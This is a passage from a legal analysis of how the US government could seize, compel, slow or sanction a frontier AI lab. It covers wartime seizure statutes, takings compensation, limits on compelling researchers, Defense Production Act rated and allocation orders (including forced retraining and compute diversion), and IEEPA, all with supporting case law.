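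Montgomery Ward's lawyers argued that a retailer was not a "plant, mine, or facility" equipped to manufacture, produce, or mine goods for the war, according to Lawfare's *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*. That wording came from the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, which had extended the 1940 predecessor of section 3816 to labor disputes. A federal district judge agreed with the company in January 1945, but a divided appeals court reversed him that June, reading the statute's word "production" to include distribution. The Army returned the business before the Supreme Court could rule, and the Court set the judgment aside because nothing was left to decide.

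A model developer looks more like a producer than a department store does, so the appeals court's reasoning would favor the government. But the decision has little force as precedent, and the court issued it during a world war, under a statute that has since expired. The seizure also went ahead while its legality was unsettled, and the government held the stores for months after the district judge ruled against it.

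### What the government would have to pay

Every seizure statute described here provides for compensation, and the Fifth Amendment would require it anyway. Courts normally award market value, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. They base the award on the owner's loss, so the property's military value to the government does not by itself raise the price.

A lab's weights and research methods can be property under the Fifth Amendment. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about health and safety data that a pesticide maker had given to the Environmental Protection Agency, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets recognized by state law are protected property and that their value lies in the owner's right to exclude others. For data submitted while the law promised confidentiality, the government could owe compensation even if it only used the data to assess a competitor's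 application. By that reasoning, a lab could claim payment if the government copied its files, even if the lab kept the originals.

*Monsanto* also helps the government, since the company had no claim for data it submitted after Congress had changed the law to allow disclosure. It knew the terms when it sought permission to sell. Congress could try the same approach by requiring labs to deposit their weights in return for a license. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), however, the Court refused to treat the ordinary sale of raisins as a special benefit that the government could exchange for part of the crop. The Court distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides, and a government lawyer would say that a frontier model is more like a pesticide.

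Patents and copyrights fall under a separate law, 28 U.S.C. 1498. If the government or its authorized contractor uses a patented invention or infringes a copyright, the owner can sue for money in the Court of Federal Claims but cannot get a court order to stop the use. The law does not cover trade secrets or require anyone to hand over files, so it would be useful mainly after officials had obtained the lab's code. Copyright probably protects that code, but its protection of the weights is much more doubtful because a training process produced them, not a human author.

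Compensation for a temporary takeover starts with rent. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Army had taken over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years. The company had no other plant and had to stop serving its customers. The Court held that the owner could recover the lost value of its customer relationships in addition to rent for the building and machinery. A lab whose business customers moved to competitors during a takeover would make the same claim.

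In 1943, the government took over a coal mine to prevent a strike and held it for just over five months, leaving the company's managers to run it. The Supreme Court still found a taking in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) and awarded the company $2,241.26 for losses from a government-ordered wage increase. Four Justices thought that a government that takes over a business should generally bear the business's losses. Justice Reed, who cast the fifth vote, would have covered only losses caused by the government's control. For a lab that was losing money before the seizure, this difference could be worth billions of dollars.

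The government might owe a lab nothing for ordering it to halt. In 1942 the War Production Board closed nonessential gold mines to free miners and equipment for other work. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) that this was not a taking, because the government had neither occupied nor used the mines. The government would have a similar defense if a president stopped a training run, but not if the president took the weights and used them. The need to pay for the weights gives officials a reason to prefer a halt.

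### Pricing a lab that investors value at a trillion dollars

OpenAI and Anthropic filed for initial public offerings in June 2026, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations, according to Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. Once the shares were trading, a court could start from their market price, but it would still have to decide what the government had taken.

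If officials took the whole company permanently, investors would ask for its full value. If they took it for 60 days, a court would look for a fair rent. For a lab worth $1 trillion with a fair annual return of 10%, that would be about $16 billion, not counting lost customers. If officials took one copy of a model for military use, the price might be what a customer would pay for a license with the same rights, but there is no market for such licenses to unreleased frontier weights. If the government shared the copy with the lab's competitors, the lab's loss could approach the full value of its lead over them.

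The prices investors paid would also be hard to use because they include expectations about models that do not exist yet. The government would argue that much of this value was speculation, and the lab would answer that buyers had been willing to pay it. jhallard expects the mere threat of a takeover to push valuations down, so the choice of valuation date could change the award enormously. Courts generally try to exclude changes in value caused by the government's project, but they would struggle to separate the effect of feared seizure from that of ordinary doubts about an AI company.

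If a seizure had a sound statutory basis, the government could carry it out long before it paid in full or even knew the total cost. Under the Communications Act, the president sets an amount and asks Congress to fund it. An owner who rejects the amount receives 75% of it and can sue for the rest. In other cases, a court can award compensation years later, usually paid from a permanent appropriation called the Judgment Fund. When Congress has authorized a taking and the owner can sue for payment, courts will not normally block it just because the owner has not yet been paid.

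### Why staff can't be seized

The government cannot take a company's employees along with its buildings, no matter how much compensation it pays. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), the Supreme Court said that the right to quit is a worker's main defense against an oppressive employer. Courts can order people who break an employment contract to pay damages, but they do not order them to return to work.

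Even in wartime, Congress did not force individuals to keep working at seized plants. The War Labor Disputes Act made it a crime to organize a strike at such a plant, but expressly protected an individual who simply stopped working. The Defense Production Act has excluded "contracts of employment" from its priority orders since 1950. Section 3816 keeps federal and state employment standards in force at a seized facility. A federal manager of a seized lab could give researchers instructions and dismiss them for refusing, but dismissal would not help the government retain them.

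Conscription is the main exception to the ban on forced labor. The Supreme Court held in 1918 that a military draft is not involuntary servitude, but the general authority to draft people ended in 1973 and only Congress can restore it. In 1946 Truman asked Congress for power to draft striking railroad workers into the Army. The House agreed within hours, but the Senate refused. A draft of AI researchers would face the same obstacle in Congress, and a drafted researcher could still do poor work. In jhallard's scenario, staff who object to a compelled project finish it but take twice as long as usual.

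Officials would then have to rely on pay and persuasion to keep employees. They could offer retention bonuses, let unvested shares vest on their old schedule, and promise limits on how the military would use the model. More money may have little effect because, according to jhallard, many leading researchers already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Compensation for a permanent seizure could even make employees more likely to leave, because it would pay them for the shares they already own and remove a financial reason to stay.

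Contracts can protect a lab's information better than they can retain its researchers. A researcher who leaves must still honor a valid confidentiality agreement. Federal trade secret law also allows a court to forbid disclosure, but not to block a new job merely because of what the person knows. The AI agents that do much of the hypothetical lab's research have no right to resign under current law.

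## What can the Defense Production Act make a lab do?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defense while owners keep their companies. Congress passed it early in the Korean War with seven titles, and three remain. Title I lets the president give companies orders. Title III lets the government offer loans, subsidies and purchase commitments to get something made, but companies can decline. Title VII contains the definitions, a power to demand information and legal protection for companies that obey.

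The act's definition of "national defense" also covers energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure, and agencies have used the act after hurricanes and during the COVID-19 pandemic. An order for a model that finds flaws in power-grid software would easily fit this definition. Unlike the 1948 seizure law, the act covers services, so officials can use it to order access to a model over the internet.

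### Priority, acceptance and allocation

Title I's main provision, 50 U.S.C. 4511(a), lets the president require companies to put contracts he considers necessary for national defense ahead of all others. To secure that priority, he can make anyone he finds "capable of their performance" accept such contracts. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defense.

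Presidents have delegated these powers to cabinet departments, and the Commerce Department writes the rules for most industrial goods and services. A rated order is a government order under the act that a company must accept and fill before other customers' orders, unless a listed exception applies. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021), by James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, reports that the Defense Department alone places about 300,000 rated orders a year. Most have a DO rating, which puts them ahead of ordinary commercial work. The rarer DX rating needs approval from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense and puts an order ahead of DO orders too.

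Allocation is much less common. During the Korean War, officials used it to divide copper, aluminum and other materials between military and civilian production. Baker thought the executive branch had hardly used it since, and described its wording as the kind that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". Rozenshtein counts the pandemic as a later use. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued an allocation order that barred exports of certain masks and gloves without the agency's approval.

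The Supreme Court interpreted almost the same wording in *L. P. Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944), under a wartime rationing law. Officials had cut off a fuel-oil dealer's supplies for a year because the dealer broke the rationing rules. The Court held that the power to allocate scarce oil included the power to keep it from a dealer who distributed it badly. But it warned that different considerations would apply if officials cut off a dealer for reasons unrelated to distributing oil.

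Under section 4511(b), the president cannot use these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without seriously disrupting that market. This limit probably would not apply to an order to one lab for a model it already sells, but it might apply to an order deciding which American businesses may use frontier models.

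### A rated order, from issue to delivery

Suppose the Pentagon wants the hypothetical lab's best released model for cyber defense within 30 days. An official must first determine in writing that the program promotes national defense. A contracting officer then sends the lab an order with a rating, a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count), a signature and a statement that the order is rated.

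The lab must accept or reject a DX order in writing within 10 working days, and a DO order within 15. In some emergencies, officials can shorten these deadlines to a few hours. If the lab can't deliver on time, it must reject the delivery date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It can't reject the date because of commitments to commercial customers, and it can't charge the Pentagon more than it charges for a comparable unrated order. Under 15 C.F.R. 700.13, it may reject the order on certain grounds unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

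| Ground for rejecting a rated order | How the lab might use it |
|---|---|
| The buyer will not meet the seller's regular terms of sale or payment. | The Pentagon will not accept the usage policy that applies to every other customer. |
| The company does not supply the item or perform the service. | The Pentagon wants a retrained model, or a copy of weights that the lab never sells. |
| The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years. | The Pentagon wants the unreleased model that the lab keeps for research. |
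| Filling the order would violate another Commerce Department order under the same laws. | An earlier order has already reserved the computing power. |

None of these grounds lets the lab refuse if the Pentagon wants a released model on ordinary terms. The lab must accept the order, and its engineers must put the Pentagon's requests ahead of everyone else's. If they need more computing power to do this, the lab must pass the order's priority rating on to its cloud companies, which then have to fill the lab's order before their commercial customers' orders.

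Some of the lab's business customers may get slower service and sue. Section 707 protects a company from damages for acts that result from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court applied this protection to airliners delivered late because of the Vietnam War, even though officials had often used informal pressure. Baker doubts that section 707 covers tort claims, such as a suit by someone injured by a faulty product. The Supreme Court held in *Hercules v. United States* (1996) that the section gives a company a defense but doesn't require the government to reimburse the company. A lab that delivered an experimental model under orders could therefore still face large claims.

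Willfully refusing an order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The fine is negligible for a frontier lab, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. A federal court can also order the lab to comply. The lab can ask the Commerce Department for an exception, but it has to obey in the meantime. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who co-wrote the 2024 survey of existing authorities, expected a lab to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to block the order, according to Rozenshtein.

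The Pentagon still has to pay for a rated order, and the rating provides no funding. The stopgap funding law that runs to December 11, 2026, bars the use of defense funds to start new production, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. An agency that already buys access to a model could therefore place a rated order more easily than one that needed a new program.

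### Must a company supply what it does not already make?

Section 4511 can be read to cover only existing contracts or to cover new ones too. Baker notes that the president can prioritize performance "under contracts", which suggests contracts that already exist. But the same sentence lets him require "acceptance" of contracts, which suggests new ones. The regulations require companies to accept new orders but let them reject orders for things they do not supply. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that the government can make a company accept an order even for a product it does not ordinarily make. Baker replies that such a duty "ought to be clearly stated in the law".

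The agencies can point to the word "capable", since a company may be capable of making something it has never sold. The best textual answer is that the president can compel a company to accept an order only "for the purpose of assuring such priority". A company that doesn't make the product has no other orders for it, so the government's order has nothing to take priority over. Congress also knew how to write the broader rule, because its 1948 seizure law expressly covers facilities that a company could readily convert. It did not use those words in section 4511 two years later.

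The pandemic did not settle whether the act can make a company accept orders for products it does not ordinarily produce. In March 2020 President Trump directed his health secretary to use the act to make General Motors accept orders for ventilators. The company was already preparing to build them with a medical manufacturer, so no court had to decide whether it could have refused.

The Commerce Department can override the regulation that lets companies refuse orders for products they do not supply. This may help the government less than it appears to, because a department cannot use its own regulation to acquire a power Congress never granted. Rozenshtein thinks an order becomes harder to defend the further it goes beyond priority access to an existing product. The major questions doctrine also makes such orders harder to defend.

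### The same model without usage restrictions

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred uses such as autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026, Rozenshtein distinguished between a demand to remove the contract's limits and a demand to retrain the model.

If officials want only the contractual limits removed, they can argue that they are ordering an existing product, because the weights and capabilities would stay the same. The lab would answer that its restrictions are part of the service and that no customer can buy the model without them. It could also cite the regulation on regular terms of sale, though the Commerce Department could override that. Bullock thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the law arguably favored the government because the allocation power is so broad, especially the words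 "upon such conditions".

Commerce Department regulations weaken the allocation argument because they reserve allocation for cases where priority orders cannot meet defense needs or would severely disrupt the economy for a long time. Computing power can run short, but permission to use a model for surveillance is not scarce in the same way, since the lab could grant it to any number of customers. Officials could change the regulations, but a court would probably hold them to the existing ones until they did.

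The lab's position would also be weaker if it had removed the same restriction for a private company or another agency, because it could hardly claim that it had never offered an unrestricted model. A restriction that applied to every customer would be easier to defend. On balance, an order to drop contractual restrictions is a plausible but contestable use of the act.

### Forced retraining and the iPhone cases

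A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government would rely on the act's definition of services, which includes work needed for the development of a critical technology item. Retraining could fit that definition, but the lab would argue that it trains models for itself and does not sell training as a service. A lab that already customizes models for paying clients would have more trouble making that argument. The lab could also point out that a rated order needs a delivery date, which it may be unable to give honestly if nobody knows how to remove a refusal without damaging the model.

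Rozenshtein compares such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other powers. In a Brooklyn drug case, a magistrate judge refused the request because the government wanted him to use "authority that Congress chose not to confer". The phone in that case ran an older operating system that Apple could already bypass, so Apple would not have had to write new software.

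The San Bernardino case is closer to forced retraining. After a terrorist attack there, the FBI wanted Apple to write a version of its operating system without the features that stopped investigators from guessing a phone's passcode. Apple estimated that this would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. A judge ordered Apple to help, but the government dropped the case in March 2016 because someone else had unlocked the phone. No court made a final ruling in the dispute on whether a company must build a product that defeats its own safeguards.

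The government's main advantage under the Defense Production Act is that the law expressly lets the president compel companies to accept work, while the All Writs Act fills gaps in the powers of courts. But the iPhone cases still show why a judge might hesitate. A lab's researchers might have to experiment for months to comply, whereas Apple's engineers already knew how to write the software.

### Is training a model a form of speech?

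Apple also argued that writing code under orders would be compelled speech, and a lab could make a similar claim about an order to retrain its model. The First Amendment generally prevents the government from making people express a message they reject. If the people who train a model make editorial choices about what it says and refuses, an order to reverse those choices could force them to express values they oppose.

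The lab would cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that social media platforms can engage in protected expression when they select and arrange other people's posts under their own standards. But several Justices were wary of extending that principle, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether it would apply if a platform left those choices to an AI tool. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The lab could reply that its claim concerns the researchers who decide how a model should behave, so it doesn't matter whether the model is a speaker.

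The government's best answer is *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), about a law that effectively required universities to admit military recruiters. The Court held that the law regulated conduct and that nobody would assume a law school agreed with the recruiters it admitted. People would be even less likely to attribute a model's answers to the lab if the model ran on a classified network. But because retraining a model is closer to creating something than to admitting recruiters, the lab could point to *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Court held that Colorado could not force a designer to create wedding websites with messages she opposed.

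Whether retraining is protected expression probably depends on the task. The claim is more plausible if the order changes how a general assistant discusses moral questions than if it makes a model identify vehicles in satellite images, which is hard to describe as a message. Even if retraining is protected, a court could allow the order if the government had a compelling need and no less intrusive alternative. A competitor willing to supply the same model would be such an alternative, but if the lab is six months ahead, the government could argue that no competitor has an equivalent.

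### Copies of the weights and other information

Section 4511 gives officials no clear power to demand a copy of the unreleased weights. The lab sells access to models and keeps this one for its own research, so it could cite the regulations on items it doesn't supply and on items made for its own use. The government could argue that the weights are a product and that the act's definition of materials is broad enough to cover them. But an order to hand over property permanently looks like the requisition power that lapsed in 1953. If the lab had already installed another model on government machines, officials could at least claim that it supplies copies as well as access. The two sides would then argue over whether the unreleased model was a different item.

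Officials can much more easily get information about the lab. Section 705 lets the president demand reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony when necessary to administer the act, including for studies of industry's capabilities. President George H. W. Bush complained in 1992 that such inquiries could "intrude inappropriately" into business in peacetime. The Commerce Department already surveys companies about their research, manufacturing processes and strategy. Baker suggested using section 705 to forecast breakthroughs in AI.

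President Biden's 2023 AI order relied on this power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports from companies training models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but it did not finish the rule before President Trump revoked the order. Officials could use a new survey to ask the hypothetical lab how much of its research is done by AI and how quickly its lead is growing. They could probably also obtain the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's published assessment. If the lab requests confidentiality, officials cannot publish the answers unless the president finds that withholding them would harm national defense.

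Weights are also information in the everyday sense, so officials might try to obtain them under section 705, arguing that they need the model to assess the lab's capabilities. But testing the model on the lab's premises would probably serve that purpose, and using it in military operations would go well beyond administering the act. A court could reasonably read section 705 as allowing the government to learn about an industrial asset but not to use it.

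### Can officials stop a training run or take away its computing power?

A priority order requires a company to do something sooner, so it is poorly suited to making a company stop. An allocation order is more promising because, under the Commerce Department's regulations, it can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, stop using certain facilities, or divert them to another purpose. In November 1951, the agency that ran Korean War production controls banned the manufacture of color television sets to save materials for defense. It relaxed the ban the next year and ended it in March 1953.

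The ban on color television is a useful precedent for halting a technology, but it depended on shortages elsewhere in the economy. If officials ordered a lab to stop training because its model is dangerous, they would not be distributing anything, and the lab could cite *Steuart* to argue that the halt has nothing to do with allocation. The government would have a stronger case if the Pentagon needed the same chips for its own work.

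Officials might then slow the lab without ordering it to stop. They could place large DX orders with the lab's two cloud companies, which would have to serve the Pentagon first and give the lab whatever capacity remained. If the lab lost 60% of its chips and training slowed in proportion, a 90-day training run would take 225 days. That delay would use up most of a six-month lead over a competitor that kept working at its usual pace. If the lab sued the cloud companies for breach of contract, they could use section 707 as a defense.

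At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, 100,000 chips would cost the Pentagon $7.2 million a day, or about $1.3 billion over six months. An allocation order could instead require the cloud companies to reserve capacity for future defense work. Regulations require officials to distribute such orders fairly among suppliers, so singling out the two companies that serve one lab would look suspicious. The limit on controlling the civilian market might not help the lab, because it concerns the general distribution of a material, while these orders would affect a service from two suppliers.

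Judges would probably defer to a credible claim that the military needs computing power, even if officials also welcomed the delay to the lab. They would have less reason to defer if the chips sat idle for months or went to the lab's competitors. They would be most likely to block the order if internal documents showed that officials had invented the military need as an excuse to slow the lab.

The act gives much less support for the demands to keep research secret and to replace the chief executive. Officials could include confidentiality terms in a defense contract, but those would cover only the lab's work under that contract. Nothing in section 4511 lets the president choose a company's managers.

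### Is the act still in force?

Most of the act is temporary, and Congress has renewed it more than 50 times. One renewal was due to expire on September 30, 2025, as Ankura's *5 Key Takeaways From The House Financial Services Committee Hearing* (2025) noted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025), Trump signed a stopgap funding bill on November 12 that extended the act. The main powers therefore appear to have lapsed for about six weeks. Congress later extended them to September 30, 2026.

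The current stopgap also extends the Defense Production Act, with Section 2004 changing the expiry date in the U.S. Code to December 11, 2026. The Senate approved the stopgap 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and Trump signed it on September 2, according to the National Law Review (2026).

The December 11 deadline still stood as of December 3 (The Rio Times, *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown*, 2026). Another stopgap seemed likely. The White House had suggested that it end on March 31, while some Democrats wanted February (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). But a law that only continued funding would not extend the Defense Production Act, so Congress would need to include a provision like section 2004 again or renew the act separately. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, so a short extension would leave the terms of any longer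 renewal to them and a Republican president.

If Congress misses the deadline, the president will lose the power to issue new priority and allocation orders under the act. Companies will generally still have to fill contracts they have already accepted. The liability shield and the power to approve voluntary agreements among companies are permanent. Trump used the power to approve agreements for munitions in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Section 705 states that the president can demand information for two years after the act ends, although Congress listed that section among those that expire.

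The government has managed without the act before. After it lapsed in October 1990, during the buildup to the Gulf War, President Bush told agencies in January 1991 to place priority orders under older laws, including the 1948 seizure law. The Commerce Department's regulations still rely on that law, alongside the act. But the 1948 law does not cover services, so a lab could refuse an order under it for access to its model over the internet.

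## Can emergency economic powers reach an American lab?

If the Defense Production Act lapsed, the president would still have the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which is permanent and underlies most American sanctions. IEEPA lets him freeze property and forbid transactions broadly enough to ruin a company. But he can use it only against a threat from abroad, and it mainly covers property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. Its reach over an American lab therefore depends on the lab's foreign connections.

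### Declaring an emergency, and ending it

The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* requires the president to declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy before using these powers. The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and the president can't use the emergency to deal with a different threat.

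A lab's six-month lead is domestic, so officials would have to describe the danger as foreign, such as a rival government's efforts to steal the model. This would not be difficult. In August 2023, President Biden declared an emergency over China's development of sensitive technologies, including AI, and the Treasury Department used IEEPA to restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies starting in January 2025. In a 2024 survey, Bullock and colleagues listed IEEPA among the laws in use for overseeing AI.

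Judges seldom question whether an emergency is real, but they may ask whether an order deals with it. In 2025 the Court of International Trade struck down some of President Trump's tariffs because they pressured foreign governments without directly dealing with drug smuggling. The Supreme Court later ruled against the tariffs on other grounds, so this question remains unsettled. If the declared threat were foreign theft, a lab could make the same objection to an order to stop training, since better security would address the theft more directly.

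The National Emergencies Act sets the procedure for declaring and ending an emergency. The president has to send his declaration to Congress, publish it and name the statutory powers he intends to use. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. Under the U.S. Code's *National emergencies*, he can also end it earlier by proclamation, or Congress can end it by joint resolution. The resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Congress has not followed the schedule of six-monthly votes on each emergency that the act's text suggests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*.

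Presidents usually renew national emergencies. Dozens declared under IEEPA remain in effect, including the first, declared in 1979 during the Iranian hostage crisis. On February 11, 2026, the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canadian goods, and the Senate referred the resolution to its Finance Committee the next day, according to a bill tracker's entry, *HJRES-72*. With 430 members voting, the House would have needed 287 votes to override a veto.

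### What counts as a foreign interest?

During an emergency, the president can investigate, block, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest". Dealings include holding, using, transferring, importing and exporting the property.

Courts have read "any interest" broadly. In December 2001 the Treasury froze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity it was investigating for links to terrorism. The charity argued that it was an American corporation and owned everything in its accounts. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court ruled against the charity because the money was for the benefit of people abroad, which the judges considered more important than who held legal title.

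The hypothetical lab holds its assets mainly for American shareholders. Its foreign shareholders also benefit when the lab does well, but company law separates a shareholder's stock from the company's own property, as the Supreme Court noted in *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003). Similarly, the Treasury automatically treats a company as blocked only when blocked people together own at least half of it. Under that approach, an order against a foreign investor with 5% of the lab would freeze the investor's stake but not the lab's weights.

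A government lawyer could argue that a foreign investor's 5% stake is some interest in everything the lab owns. Taken literally, this argument would let the president regulate almost any large American company, because nearly all have some foreign shareholders. A court would probably want a closer connection, such as an investor's contractual right to a copy of the model.

| Foreign link | What officials could probably do | What they could not do on that basis |
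|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Freeze their shares, dividends and votes, and stop them from investing more | Take control of the weights or of American shareholders' stock |
| Customers | Forbid sales to them and payments from them | Regulate the lab's service to American customers |
| Employees | Freeze their shares and restrict payments to them | Claim the work they did for the lab, or make them stay |
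| Data centers abroad | Forbid payments to foreign owners and transfers of the weights to those sites | Control the data centers the lab uses in the United States |
| Chip suppliers | Block imports of new processors | Take processors that American companies already own |

Officials would have their strongest case if the lab were about to send its weights to a foreign buyer. The buyer would have an interest in the weights, and IEEPA expressly covers transfers and exports. This supports Redwood Research's view that a president could use the law to stop a lab from leaving the country. A training run in an American data center, on American-owned chips and with American money, involves no obvious foreign interest.

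### Cutting a lab off

Suppose officials concluded that the lab was secretly working for a foreign military and blocked all its property. Banks would freeze its accounts. Its cloud companies, customers and suppliers would have to stop dealing with it unless the Treasury gave them a license. Anyone who willfully broke the order could face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. IEEPA also shields companies from liability for good-faith compliance, so the lab would probably lose if it sued a cloud company for cutting off its service. Within days, the lab might be unable to train models or pay salaries.

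The Treasury can block property while it is still investigating. It froze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, this way in February 2006. In August 2009 a federal judge held that the freeze violated the Fourth Amendment because officials had not obtained a warrant. A lab that won on the same grounds after a similar wait of three and a half years would already have lost a six-month lead.

Without evidence that the lab was working for foreigners, officials would have to restrict its foreign dealings one by one. If it earned $40 billion a year, 30% of it abroad, a ban on foreign sales would cost it $1 billion a month. Officials could also block foreign investment it needed for its next data center and imports of the processors it had ordered, most of which come from Taiwan. These measures could slow the lab considerably, but it could keep training on the chips it already had and seek funding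 in the United States.

These powers would not put the government in charge of the lab. Officials would need its staff, computing power and cash flow to run it, and a complete freeze would cut off all three. The Treasury could license enough transactions to keep the lab working on approved projects, which would give officials a great deal of influence. But a license only lifts a prohibition, so the lab could legally reject the terms and shut down.

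### Freezing property and taking title

A freeze doesn't change who owns the property, and the government usually owes the owner no compensation. In *Paradissiotis v. United States* (2002), a federal appeals court held that the government owed nothing to a Cypriot oil executive whose stock options in an American company had expired while sanctions stopped him from exercising them.

IEEPA allows confiscation only if the country is fighting an armed conflict or a foreign state or foreign citizens have attacked it. The president can then take title to the property of foreign people, organizations or countries that he determines planned, authorized, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. Congress added this power after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and President George W. Bush used it in March 2003 to take about $1.7 billion of Iraqi state money held in American banks.

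The fighting with Iran in 2026 arguably met the first condition, but an American lab is not a foreign person or organization. If Iranian hackers stole a copy of the lab's model and the president treated the theft as an attack, he could use this power to confiscate any property the hackers had in the United States, but not to take the lab's own copy of the model.

The Trading with the Enemy Act, a 1917 law whose broadest powers now apply only in wartime, goes further. In 1942 officials used it to seize more than 90% of the stock of General Aniline & Film, an American chemical company that they believed a German firm secretly owned through Switzerland. The government controlled the company until 1965. In the 2026 tariff case, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out that Congress had omitted from IEEPA the older law's general power to take title to property. Even the older law covers only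 foreign property, so it would not give the government control of a lab that Americans mostly own.

### Informational materials and the TikTok cases

IEEPA does not let the president restrict, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials in any format. Congress added this exemption in 1988 and widened it in 1994. The statute's examples include films, photographs, artworks and news feeds. Another exemption covers personal communications that transfer nothing of value.

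In 2020 these exemptions helped defeat President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app. That August he prohibited transactions with its owner, ByteDance. The Commerce Department then told American companies to stop distributing the app in September and hosting it in November. On September 27, Judge Carl Nichols in Washington suspended the ban on downloads hours before it was due to take effect. The government argued that it was regulating business services, not videos, but Nichols reasoned that the ban would still indirectly restrict the exchange of informational materials. On October 30, in a case brought by three TikTok creators, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania relied on the same exemption to block the November restrictions.

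President Biden withdrew the order in June 2021, before any appeals court had ruled on it, so the decisions do not bind other courts. In 2024 Congress passed a law aimed specifically at TikTok's Chinese ownership, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

If officials forbade a lab to serve foreign users, the lab could cite the TikTok decisions, since a chatbot also sends users text and images. But Treasury regulations generally limit the exemption for informational materials to those that already exist. People had already made the videos on TikTok, whereas a model writes a new answer to each request. Weights are literally information, but they work more like software than like a film. The exemption also excludes exports that the government controls on national security grounds, so an export rule that covered the weights would greatly weaken the lab's argument. The exemption would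 not protect a foreign investor's shares, because it concerns only imports and exports.

### The 2026 tariff ruling

In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 on February 20, 2026, that IEEPA's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property does not authorize tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on imports from all trading partners. The majority noted that IEEPA never mentions tariffs or duties, while the laws that do allow tariffs set clear limits on them. The government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. IEEPA's power to "regulate" also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so reading the word to include taxation would have made part of the law unconstitutional.

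Only three of the six Justices, Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. They stressed that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost 50 years and that the government expected the tariffs to cut the deficit by $4 trillion. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Jackson thought the ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Kagan combined IEEPA's nine verbs with its 11 kinds of dealings to get 99 permitted actions, and found that none of the other 98 raised revenue.

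Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. By his count, six members of the Supreme Court would not apply it there, and he considered the question open.

The ruling does little to protect a lab's foreign investors. IEEPA expressly allows the president to block their property, as presidents have done to foreigners for decades. An order telling the lab how to train its models would be much more vulnerable in court. The government could cite the words "direct and compel" and "use", but no president has applied them to a domestic research project before. Roberts's group would probably treat that novelty as a warning. The lab's size would add to their concern, since the doctrine has already defeated a policy worth nearly $50 billion and the lab could be a trillion-dollar company. Kagan described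 the 98 other actions as penalties, restrictions or controls on foreign commerce, and a training run in Texas is hard to describe that way. The dissenters would be more receptive to the government, but their foreign affairs argument is weaker when the order concerns an American company's work at home.

### *Dames & Moore* and the case for deference

The government's best precedent is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). Dames & Moore, an American engineering company, was owed more than $3 million for work on a planned nuclear plant in Iran. It sued, and a court attached Iranian bank assets to secure payment. In January 1981, President Carter agreed to return Iranian assets and send such claims to an international tribunal to free the American hostages in Tehran. The company challenged the orders that carried out the deal.

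The Supreme Court upheld them. It found that IEEPA's wording allowed the president to cancel the attachments and make banks transfer the assets, which put him in the strongest of Justice Robert Jackson's three categories of presidential power. IEEPA did not authorize the suspension of lawsuits, but the Court upheld the suspension anyway because related laws showed that Congress favored broad presidential discretion and because Congress had long tolerated such settlements, of which presidents had made at least ten since 1952.

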